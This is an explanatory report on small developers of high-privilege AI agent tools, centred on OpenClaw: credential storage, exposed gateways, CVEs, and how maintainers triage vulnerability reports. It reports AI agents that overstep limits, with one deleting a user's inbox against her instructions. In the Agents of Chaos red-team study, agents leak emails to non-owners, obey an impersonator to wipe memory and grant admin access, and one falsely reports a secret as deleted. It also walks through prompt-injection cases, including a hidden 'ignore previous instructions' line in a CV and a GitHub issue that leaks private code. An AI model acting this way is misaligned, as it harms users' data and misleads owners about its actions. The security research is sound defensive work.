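# Independent developers of high-privilege AI agent tools: security, store review, law and liability

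## What these tools are and who makes them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes replies. People use agents to sort mail, fill in spreadsheets, write and run computer code, and buy things. Much of this work requires high-privilege tools, which can run commands, read private files or act in a user's accounts. Large companies make some of these tools. Individuals and small groups make many others, often unpaid and in their spare time, and publish them as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change.

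A tool's access does not depend on the size of the team that made it. For example, a mail connector that one student wrote over a weekend can access the same mailbox as one from a company with a security department. Who could prevent or repair any damage depends on what happens inside the agent between a request and its result.

### From request to action

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude.) In their worked example, a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. It goes roughly like this:

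1. The request arrives at the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and credentials. The harness assembles a long text, the prompt. It contains standing instructions, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, descriptions of the available tools (here a weather service and a spreadsheet program) and the request itself.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which usually runs on a model company's servers. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, for instance to fetch the forecast for a certain town.
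3. The harness carries out that request, attaching whatever key or password the weather service demands.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which now requests the next action: writing the figures into a file. The loop runs until the model returns an answer with no tool request in it, or until the harness reaches its limit on steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

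The model only produces text. The harness carries out the actions specified in that text, such as changing a file or sending a payment. So whoever writes the harness decides which commands run without the user's approval, which folders are off limits and where passwords are stored.

OpenAI's Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can access. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover outside tools, which need their own safeguards. The developer of a small add-on therefore has to provide them.

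### Keys and tokens

The third step needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software act as a user or account holder. The simplest kind is the API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service's API (the interface for programs rather than people). Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, calls such strings bearer secrets because whoever holds one can use it, from any machine, for anything it permits. Many stay valid until someone cancels them.

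OAuth is safer. The user clicks "connect", signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues the app an OAuth token, so the app never receives the password. The token can expire within hours and can be limited to certain actions, such as reading a calendar but not sending mail. A thief who copies an ordinary OAuth token can still use it, but for a shorter time and for fewer things.

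A tool can use OAuth only if the service it connects to offers it. Otherwise, the user supplies a long-lived key, which the tool has to store. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that many of these keys were stored in plain text files, some of which any program or user on the same computer could read. One volunteer-made connector for the design service Figma saved its users' tokens that way. Anthropic's Claude Desktop app also kept its configuration, including keys, in a file with similarly loose permissions. Windows and macOS both have a built-in encrypted store for such secrets. Moving the keys there is a modest change, but each tool's developer has to make it.

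Agents accumulate credentials because they become more useful with every service they can reach, and each service requires its own. A personal assistant needs a key for the model company, access to mail and calendar, and whatever each add-on requires. Coding agents often use the credentials already on a programmer's machine. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists two less obvious kinds: session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and one-time passwords that arrive by email. An agent that reads the mail can also read those passwords, which may open services that nobody meant to connect to it.

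### Why anything the agent reads can be an attack

All this matters more because agents can follow instructions that don't come from their users. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the system may do so.

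Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers learned to send the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats them as commands. David C argues that no such separation exists inside a language model, which takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely. The advice is to assume that an attacker may one day steer the model, and to limit what the tools would let the attacker do.

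Ganesan describes a 2025 case on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. A malicious post in a public project's issue tracker led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. One token covered every project the user could reach.

Model companies have since made these attacks much harder. Willison (2026) described an email assistant, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, that withstood about 6,000 attempts to trick it. The later Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6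 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text. It failed more often, on 3.77% of attacks, when the text was hidden in material such as emails, webpages, files and tool responses.

Those rates come from companies' own tests and don't measure the odds of a break-in, but they are not zero. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in a Gray Swan competition, and no model proved immune. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. A mail agent reads whatever strangers send it, so an attacker can keep trying.

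This progress helps small developers, since a better model protects every harness that uses it without any work by the maintainer, the person who controls what a project merges and releases. But the user often picks the model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an assistant that one developer began in late 2025, works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others. The cheapest of these models may not be the most resistant.

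### Who sits where

Seven parties have a hand in what an agent does.

| Layer | Its part in the work | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Trains the model and runs it | A few large firms |
| Harness | Assembles the prompt, executes tool requests, keeps memory and credentials | Anyone from OpenAI to a single volunteer |
| MCP server | Connects the agent to one service or data source, such as a mailbox | Companies and a great many individuals |
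| Skill | Teaches the agent a task through written instructions, sometimes with code, and runs with the agent's permissions | Mostly individuals |
| Store | Lists skills or connectors for download, with or without checking them | Harness projects, companies, volunteers |
| Account provider | Issues keys and tokens, and can cancel them | Google, GitHub, a bank |
| User | Installs the parts, grants access, often picks the model | Anyone |

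In the GitHub case, several of these parties had a chance to stop the leak. A more resistant model might have ignored the planted text. The harness could have required the user's approval before publishing anything, and the user could have issued a token for only one project. One party can also appear in several rows, as OpenAI does with its models and Codex.

### How hobby projects came to matter

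Hobbyists built some of the early tools. In spring 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and the investor Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, a short script. Both programs had a language model work toward a goal on its own, and both drew a great deal of attention. The models of that year often got stuck, and few people relied on either program for real work.

Connecting a model to outside services was also tedious. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who builds a shopping assistant that takes payments through the company Stripe. Two other teams then want Stripe payments in their apps, but each app uses a different programming framework, so the engineer has to write the connector two more times. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to end this repetition. A connector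 that follows the protocol, called an MCP server, works with any application that supports it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol, so a connector by an unknown author could then work with products that have millions of users.

Writing add-ons also became easier. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) compares three generations of them. A ChatGPT plugin developer had to write a formal description of the plugin's interface, operate a server and pass a review before publication. An MCP server requires working code but no review. A skill can be a single text file with two labelled fields, and the major community stores do not require review for skills either. A skill describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the tool calls when it carries out the task. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can therefore lead to different actions at different times.

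Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in October 2025. OpenClaw was first released in November and made personal agents popular within months. It runs on a machine the user controls, can access files, mail and chat apps, and can install new skills itself.

### The long tail

The long tail is the many tools that each have few users and few developers. A flaw shared by these tools is harder to fix than the same flaw in one large product. Suppose that 10,000 tools have 100 users each, with no overlap, so that together they reach a million people, the same number as one large tool. If they all contain the same flaw, one team can repair the large tool, but the small ones need 10,000 repairs by 10,000 teams. Even if 95% of those teams respond within a month, which is optimistic for people with other jobs, 500 tools and 50,000 users remain exposed. Reporting the flaw to every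 team, at 15 minutes per report, would also take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one researcher.

If every tool in the long tail of little-used tools has a different flaw, an attacker who finds one reaches 100 people, not a million. Copying reduces this advantage because any flaw in the original code or template is copied too. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) treats close similarity between different developers' code as evidence of copied implementations or shared templates.

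Real install counts can be about as small as the invented ones. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) reports 230, 195 and 187 installs for the three most-installed healthcare skills, against 6,100 for the most popular skill of any kind on the platform. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 131,727 active MCP-related projects on GitHub, of which 98,408 had fewer than three stars (GitHub's bookmarks), fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 recorded changes. Many of those are presumably experiments that only their developers ran, so the count overstates the number of little-used projects that could hurt anyone.

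Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked up the 5,326 accounts behind 42,447 skills. Individuals held 83.3% of the accounts. The median account was 8.5 years old and had eight followers, which suggests mostly ordinary programmers rather than throwaway accounts set up for fraud. An automated scan flagged at least one skill by 2,891 authors, or 63.8% of those whose skills it covered. That percentage is imprecise because the scan cannot reliably distinguish malicious code from careless code, or either from code that only looks dangerous. Still, as Liu and colleagues argue, a problem spread across that many people points more to negligence than to a small group of criminals.

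Companies publish skills too. *@skills* (2026) lists official collections from Amazon's cloud business (138 skills), Google (92) and others. The top fifteen repositories held 51% of the 56,245 skills in its sample. This partly reflects concentration among publishers, but the two largest collections re-host skills from elsewhere. A publisher with many skills may also not have a large team. A single contributor wrote 80 of the healthcare skills, leaving one account to maintain them all.

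Small teams rarely have security staff, a budget for an outside audit or anyone on call at night. Hasan and colleagues studied 1,899 MCP servers and found a median of two contributors per server. That is normal for open-source software, but most open-source software does not have access to someone's email. More money would not solve every security problem. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including one from the chip company Nvidia, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt.

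These developers offer considerable benefits. They update their tools often. The MCP servers averaged 5.5 recorded changes a week, against 2.5 for traditional open-source projects, although the typical reported problem took slightly longer to resolve. They charge nothing and build for niches, such as British tax questions, that a large company might never serve. They also publish their code. Liu and colleagues could scan 31,132 skills because anyone can download them, whereas outsiders can rarely scan a company's closed product.

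## OpenClaw: a one-person project that holds its users' credentials

OpenClaw began as an experiment by one Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, who wrote it in Vienna. He released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a lobster pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. By the end of that week it had been renamed OpenClaw and had gone viral. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, tracked growth from about 1,000 visible installations to more than 21,000 in under a week. The project soon passed 150,000 stars on GitHub, according to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*.

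OpenClaw's August release had 933 contributors, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), and TechSpot reported that 569 of them were new to the project. Far fewer people control what goes out to users. Steinberger, who also runs a team at OpenAI, wrote on OpenClaw's blog that releases used to be a one-person job and that one employee of the OpenClaw Foundation now shares the work.

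### What the gateway can reach

OpenClaw's main component is the gateway, a program that runs around the clock on the user's computer or a rented server. The user writes to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. As OpenClaw's harness, it also carries out the model's tool requests. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as of February, found that the gateway could run any command on the machine and operate a web browser. The paper also notes that companies often copy open-source agents like this one for their own products, so Steinberger's design choices affect people who have never installed OpenClaw.

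OpenClaw also has a control page, which the user opens in a browser to chat and change settings. The browser has to present a token to the gateway. According to *Network exposure*, a page of the project's documentation, anyone who holds the shared token or password has the owner's full powers.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files on the same machine. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes files for the agent's personality, its operating instructions, facts about the user, long-term memory and a daily log. The agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. So if someone plants text in an email and the agent saves it to one of these files, the text can go on affecting the agent long after the email is gone. By default, the gateway also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which might include answering mail, even if no one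 has messaged it.

Tenable, a security company, also found that early versions of OpenClaw stored API keys, user profiles and memories in plain text files. A tutorial by Datawhale, a Chinese open-source community, recommended putting the keys for model companies in a settings file in OpenClaw's folder. An attacker who gets into a typical installation therefore finds the keys to the user's other accounts in one place. Wang and colleagues point out that a mistake by the model can also cause damage without an attacker.

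### One trusted person per agent

Steinberger built OpenClaw for a single user, and its security depends on that assumption. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one "trust boundary" per gateway, meaning one person or a team whose members already trust each other. Everyone who can message the agent can use its permissions. If a user lets four friends message their agent to plan a trip, any of the four can also ask it for a file from the user's laptop, and the gateway has no rule that reserves such requests for the owner. If the user runs several agents on the same gateway, an agent outside a sandbox can by default read all the others' conversations.

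According to the same documentation, most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Its advice is to decide first who may talk to the agent, then what it may do, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model.

This is a reasonable design for a personal assistant, but strangers can still reach the agent through its owner's mail. OpenClaw's maintainers do not treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is defensible because no maintainer can fix the model, but it means users have to limit the damage themselves by choosing what the agent can access.

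Putting the gateway on the internet removes another layer of protection, because any stranger can then try to log in or exploit a flaw in the login.

### The flaw that reached local installations

The vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2026-25253 could be exploited even if the gateway was not exposed to the internet. The control page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it automatically and sent the user's stored token, without checking that the address belonged to the user's own gateway. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) describes an attack that could take milliseconds. When the user clicks a malicious link, the token goes to the attacker, who uses it to connect to the real gateway, turn off the safety controls and run commands on the user's machine.

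A distant attacker could reach a gateway that accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, because the user's browser is on that machine. The local-only setting blocks connections coming in from elsewhere, but according to the advisory in GitLab's database, the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. A malicious page open in that browser could then use the stolen token on the local gateway. A sandbox or an approval prompt would not have helped much, because whoever held the token could switch them off.

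Researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found the flaw in late January 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it in version 2026.1.29. The University of Toronto dates the first public disclosure to a press article of 3 February, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) dates the public record to 1 February. The fix was out before either date, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks.

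Only the developers could have prevented this flaw, because even a careful user with a local installation and a good password was exposed. But the fix depended on users installing the new version, and many were slow to do so. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a community review of a scan from early February, noted that 78% of the installations found on the internet still carried the names Clawdbot or Moltbot. Those versions probably lacked the fix.

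A second flaw of this kind followed within a month. Malicious websites could guess a local gateway's password by rapidly trying many, and then take over the gateway. IBM reports that researchers at Oasis Security found the flaw and that OpenClaw released a fix on 26 February.

### How many installations were on the internet

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations strangers could reach range from about 21,000 to about 245,000. Censys published a count, as did João Cruz of Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, SecurityScorecard in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and Cyera in *Claw Chain* (2026).

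| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Everything seen over the whole period |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | More than 40,000 in the first 24 hours | A live count, refreshed every 15 minutes |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 65,000 and about 180,000 | Results from two search engines, Shodan and ZoomEye |

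The counts differ partly because people kept installing the program and partly because the methods were different. Censys searched for two page titles, so it would have missed any installation that already used the name OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard covered all three names and recognised installations by their site icons, among other signs. It also counted each installation separately, even when several shared an internet address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses.

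The widely reported figure of 135,000 is a later reading of SecurityScorecard's live count, published in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. SecurityScorecard attributes the rise to new users, which is plausible, but a count that more than triples so quickly may also include installations that had already gone offline.

The 245,000 figure is a mistake. It adds Cyera's two counts, one from Shodan and one from ZoomEye, which Cyera never combined. Both services scan the same internet, so the sum counts many machines twice. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, treats the two counts as a range, but the range is so wide that neither end is a firm estimate.

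None of these figures counts break-ins. Most of the installations that Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of those it saw as vulnerable to remote takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine's article on the same research put the vulnerable share at 63%.

#### Was the gateway open by default?

According to OpenClaw's documentation on network exposure, the gateway accepts only local connections by default on an ordinary computer. Censys described the same behaviour in January. However, SiliconANGLE (2026), in its article on SecurityScorecard's findings, stated that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box". If so, the developer would bear most of the blame for the numbers above.

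The exception is Docker, which runs a program in a container, separate from the rest of the machine. Inside a container, "local" means the container itself, so even the user's own browser couldn't reach a local-only gateway. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that the setup script therefore opens the gateway to the network, and an older copy of OpenClaw's Docker guide shows the same default. SiliconANGLE's statement is therefore correct for Docker but not for the ordinary installation.

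Even a Docker installation isn't automatically reachable from the internet. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, whereas a rented server often has a public address. Docker can also carry traffic past a server's usual firewall rules, so an owner may believe the gateway is closed when it is open. Many people put a web server in front of the gateway to pass on requests. According to Tenable, early versions of the gateway could treat those requests as local and skip the login. The current version rejects such requests until the owner has configured the web server as trusted.

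Responsibility is split between the users, who chose to run the gateway on public servers, often against the documentation's advice, and the developers, who made it easy to do so unsafely.

### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when strangers can talk to OpenClaw agents. They set up six agents and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from anyone's real one), an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights.

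The researchers documented at least ten significant security breaches. Several needed no technical skill:

- A researcher who did not own the agent Ash invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent 124 records, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with that person.
- Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number that was in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, number included.
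- Someone changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account was different. In a new private channel it did not, and on the impostor's orders it deleted its own memory files and handed over administrator access.
- A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server.

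The agents resisted some attacks, refusing to fake an email's sender, for instance, and recognising certain attempts at manipulation. The study was designed to show that security failures can happen, so it gives no rate for them. It also cannot separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. The email leaks and the impersonation all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, and a more resistant model might have done better. However, the two Claude agents also ran commands and listed files for people other than their owners.

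In the post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger objected strongly that the researchers had run the agents with guardrails off, broad command access and no sandbox, and had then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The complaint about presentation has some merit. The February version of the paper by Shapira and colleagues listed the unrestricted access among the project's own choices, but did not mention that OpenClaw's security advice ruled out such a setup. A later version mentions this advice and calls the result a "homebrewed" system for many users.

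The objection explains less about the failures themselves. An agent doesn't need administrator rights to forward an email, and the virtual machines protected the researchers' personal files better than an ordinary installation on a laptop would have. The main problem was that people other than the owner could give the agents orders. Steinberger also pointed this out, saying that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent and that anyone who shares an agent shares its tools. The study is best read as a test of what happens when users ignore that rule. Some surely will, since an assistant that runs in chat apps is easy to add to a group.

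### The deleted inbox

The rule does not help when the agent misinterprets its owner's instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting email from her inbox, although she had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive and to do nothing without her approval. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. Yue messaged the agent from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

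Yue said the instruction had been lost in compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw first prompts the agent to save important information, but the model decides what counts as important. If the summary leaves out "ask me first", the model no longer has that instruction.

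A limit outside the conversation would have made a difference. The harness could have required a click before each deletion, or Yue could have connected the mailbox with a read-only token, if the mail provider offered one. Better protection against prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no attacker. Yue was an expert in making AI systems do what people intend, so it seems unfair to expect ordinary users to foresee the problem.

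### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a setup process that looks for AI credentials already on the machine, such as a ChatGPT login or an API key, and tests one before saving it. This spares new users a tedious step and also means OpenClaw can gain access to a paid account within minutes of installation. Setup now also stops if the user's choices would put the gateway on a network without requiring a login.

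The storage of secrets has improved less. Steinberger writes that OpenClaw increasingly uses references in place of secrets, which keeps the secrets out of prompts and logs, where the model might reveal them. But it still stores OAuth tokens on disk in plain text, now in a database file. OpenClaw's storage documentation warns users to treat the whole folder and its backups as credentials. Anyone who copies a backup gets working tokens. Encryption would prevent that if the key were kept elsewhere, but it would do little against a malicious program already running as the user.

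The sandbox appears to be off by default, though Steinberger advises groups and companies to turn it on. According to the trust model, commands run directly on the user's machine by default, without an approval prompt, and the maintainers regard this as a deliberate convenience. The current default is therefore closer to the setup in *Agents of Chaos* than Steinberger's objection suggests. It may also be looser than the default in February, when commands needed a person's confirmation, according to the community review of SecurityScorecard's report.

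The sandbox is not a complete barrier either. Cyera found four flaws in April 2026, two of which let an attacker read or write files outside a sandbox called OpenShell. The maintainers fixed all four by 23 April.

Version 2.0 also made it easier to share an agent, although an early description of OpenClaw on GitHub called it a "personal, single-user assistant". Several people can now join the same session, and the owner decides who may read, suggest changes or take part. According to the documentation, these permissions are not a security boundary, and neither are the roles an owner can give to teammates or the approval prompts an owner can turn on. They can prevent accidents among people who trust each other, but they will not reliably stop someone who means harm. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

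## OpenClaw's 1,309 vulnerability reports: what a small team can handle

Researchers usually tell an open-source project about a flaw through a security advisory, a report that stays private until the maintainers publish or close it. According to OpenClaw's blog, the project had 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535, closed 746 as invalid, and were presumably still reviewing the other 28.

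OpenClaw received an average of about 12 reports a day for 111 days, and the maintainers accepted nearly five a day as real. Steinberger wrote that everyone used to stop work for an advisory to reproduce the problem, fix it and ship a new version. He said this was annoying five times a year, but doing it fifteen times a day "breaks the process."

Daniel Stenberg said in a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that assessing each reported issue takes hours to days. He leads curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. OpenClaw's maintainers could surely reject some reports within minutes, so two hours per report seems a fair average to assume.

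| Assumed time per report | Total for 1,309 reports | People needed, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 655 hours | 1 |
| 2 hours | 2,618 hours | 4 |
| 4 hours | 5,236 hours | 8 |

At two hours each, just assessing the 1,309 reports would have taken four people nearly four months of full-time work, and most of the maintainers had day jobs.

### A trust model as a triage rule

Steinberger responded with a file called SECURITY.md, which he calls a triage tool. It sets out whom OpenClaw trusts and which barriers should stop an attacker. Almost anything an agent does can look dangerous, so the maintainers ask more narrowly whether the attacker got past one of those barriers.

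Under OpenClaw's policy, anyone with the gateway's token is a trusted operator. If a researcher reports that someone with the token can read every conversation on the gateway, a maintainer can close the report in minutes and link to the relevant paragraph. The report is valid if the researcher can read those conversations without a token. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of flaw), which is a bad report because the agent is meant to run commands.

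An early version of OpenClaw's policy had three exclusions: exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. OpenClaw later added gateways shared by people who don't trust each other, and attacks that require write access to the agent's own files, including its memory. OpenClaw also trusts plugins once the user installs them. If a plugin reads private files, OpenClaw treats that as expected behaviour unless the plugin also bypassed a barrier.

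Most of this is reasonable. No maintainer can protect a program from someone who already controls the computer, and curl's disclosure policy also gives examples of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities. Such documents help honest researchers too. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that AI models rate everything as critical unless given guidance, and that one project's security documentation sharply reduced false positives.

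The maintainers risk dismissing real problems by defining them as out of scope. Closing a report does not protect the users it describes, and tens of thousands of people did put their gateways on the public internet. A harder case is an agent that saves an attacker's emailed instruction to its memory. This attack combines a prompt injection with a change to the memory files, and a researcher who reports it may find that both are out of scope, even though the user only asked a mail assistant to read mail.

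In practice the maintainers have been less strict than their policy. Steinberger wrote that most of the hardening work dealt with threats that arise when several people share a gateway, a situation most users never face, and that some of it took features away from ordinary users.

Outsiders can't check how the maintainers applied the rule, because closed advisories stay private. Some of the 746 were nonsense and others may have been real problems outside the policy, but the proportions are unknown. curl now offers a partial alternative by handling flaws of low and medium severity in public. Anyone can comment on a decision, as Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). If someone objects convincingly, the team can reassess a report it had dismissed as an ordinary bug.

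### The maintainers' complaint and the researchers' case

Steinberger thinks many people report flaws for the credit. A published vulnerability usually gets a CVE, a public identifier, and he calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". His best evidence is the 109 reports marked critical. The maintainers published 14 of them and closed 95, or 87%, compared with 54% of the other reports. Reports marked critical were therefore less likely to be valid. The gap may be smaller than it looks because maintainers can lower the severity of a valid report before publishing it, removing it from the critical group.

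The researchers also have a good case. In mid-February, AISLE, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, checked the credits on all 73 advisories that OpenClaw had published by then. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* attributes 15 of them, about one in five, to AISLE's own system. One was critical, nine were high and five were moderate. The post is marketing, but the maintainers had accepted and patched all 15.

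The critical flaw was in an add-on that let people phone the agent. The owner could restrict it to certain callers, but the check compared only the end of the phone number. It also accepted an empty caller ID, so anyone who withheld their number could reach the agent and its tools. Most of the other flaws were also in checks on who may give the agent orders. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, an attacker could get past the list of permitted users by changing a display name. These are ordinary programming mistakes that fall well within the trust model, and a careful user could not have seen them.

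Fort argued that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. Later figures support this. By the end of April, the maintainers had published another 462 advisories, more than six times as many as they had published by mid-February.

Steinberger's preferred remedy is more credit for people who fix what they find, as some already have. According to *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* by oolong-tea-2026, one researcher opened eight public reports on OpenClaw on 19 March, each with a proposed fix. All eight had scores of 9.0 or more out of 10. Those scores may be too high, given what happened to most critical reports, but a working fix still saves a maintainer time.

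Many of the reports were good, although the complaint about bad ones is fair. OpenClaw published 41% of its advisories, while about 15 to 16% of the reports curl received in spring 2026 turned out to be vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because the two teams have different rules and curl's code is decades older, but it suggests that OpenClaw's main problem was the number of real flaws.

### How AI changed the load

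curl shows what AI did to a mature project with an experienced team. In 2025 seven maintainers handled three or four reports a week, as Stenberg described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Many reports were already AI-written fiction. In one, the faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened.

curl had paid rewards for real flaws since 2019, which gave people a reason to try their luck. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how Stenberg tried to discourage them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

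Then the reports improved, which made them harder to handle. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the fictional reports had stopped being a problem, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. An accurate report about an obscure combination of settings takes much longer to assess than an invented crash, because a maintainer has to work out whether it could ever hurt a user. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

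In a May post quoted in Willison's *26th May 2026* (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours. curl then accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, a break he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). But for several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day (*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*), close to OpenClaw's average in the spring.

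Some of the newer reports come from AI companies. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers, Taps 11 Firms* that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends AI-generated findings that no human has reviewed to projects that opt in. curl enrolled, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The suggested fix for that last one would have introduced the flaw it was meant to remove. Finding 41 real defects in such well-tested code is impressive, but someone at curl still had to work out which five of the 45 reports were vulnerabilities.

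#### Why maintainers can't just refuse a CVE

Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) why curl can't ignore minor flaws, as a small team might want to. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if a project refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, another organisation will issue one, and the project and everyone who uses the software will have to deal with it anyway. curl can still refuse a number for behaviour that harms no real user, and Stenberg intends to do so more often.

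Other organisations already supply vulnerability records for OpenClaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41375* (2026) shows a record from VulnCheck, a security company, for a flaw in OpenClaw's permission checks that the maintainers had described in their own advisory. The security company Corgea lists several OpenClaw entries labelled "Duplicate Advisory". A user who counts these duplicates will overestimate the number of flaws, and will waste time reading them all.

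#### Finding is faster than fixing

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the results of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected partners use its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Five months in, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 202 had fixes. Two months later, the number with fixes had reached 217, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Maintainers account for only part of the delay, because by September Anthropic had put just 2,736 of the findings on its disclosure ledger.

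### Staff, sponsors and a foundation

An early OpenClaw policy described the project as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay for reports, but it had a named security lead, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation.

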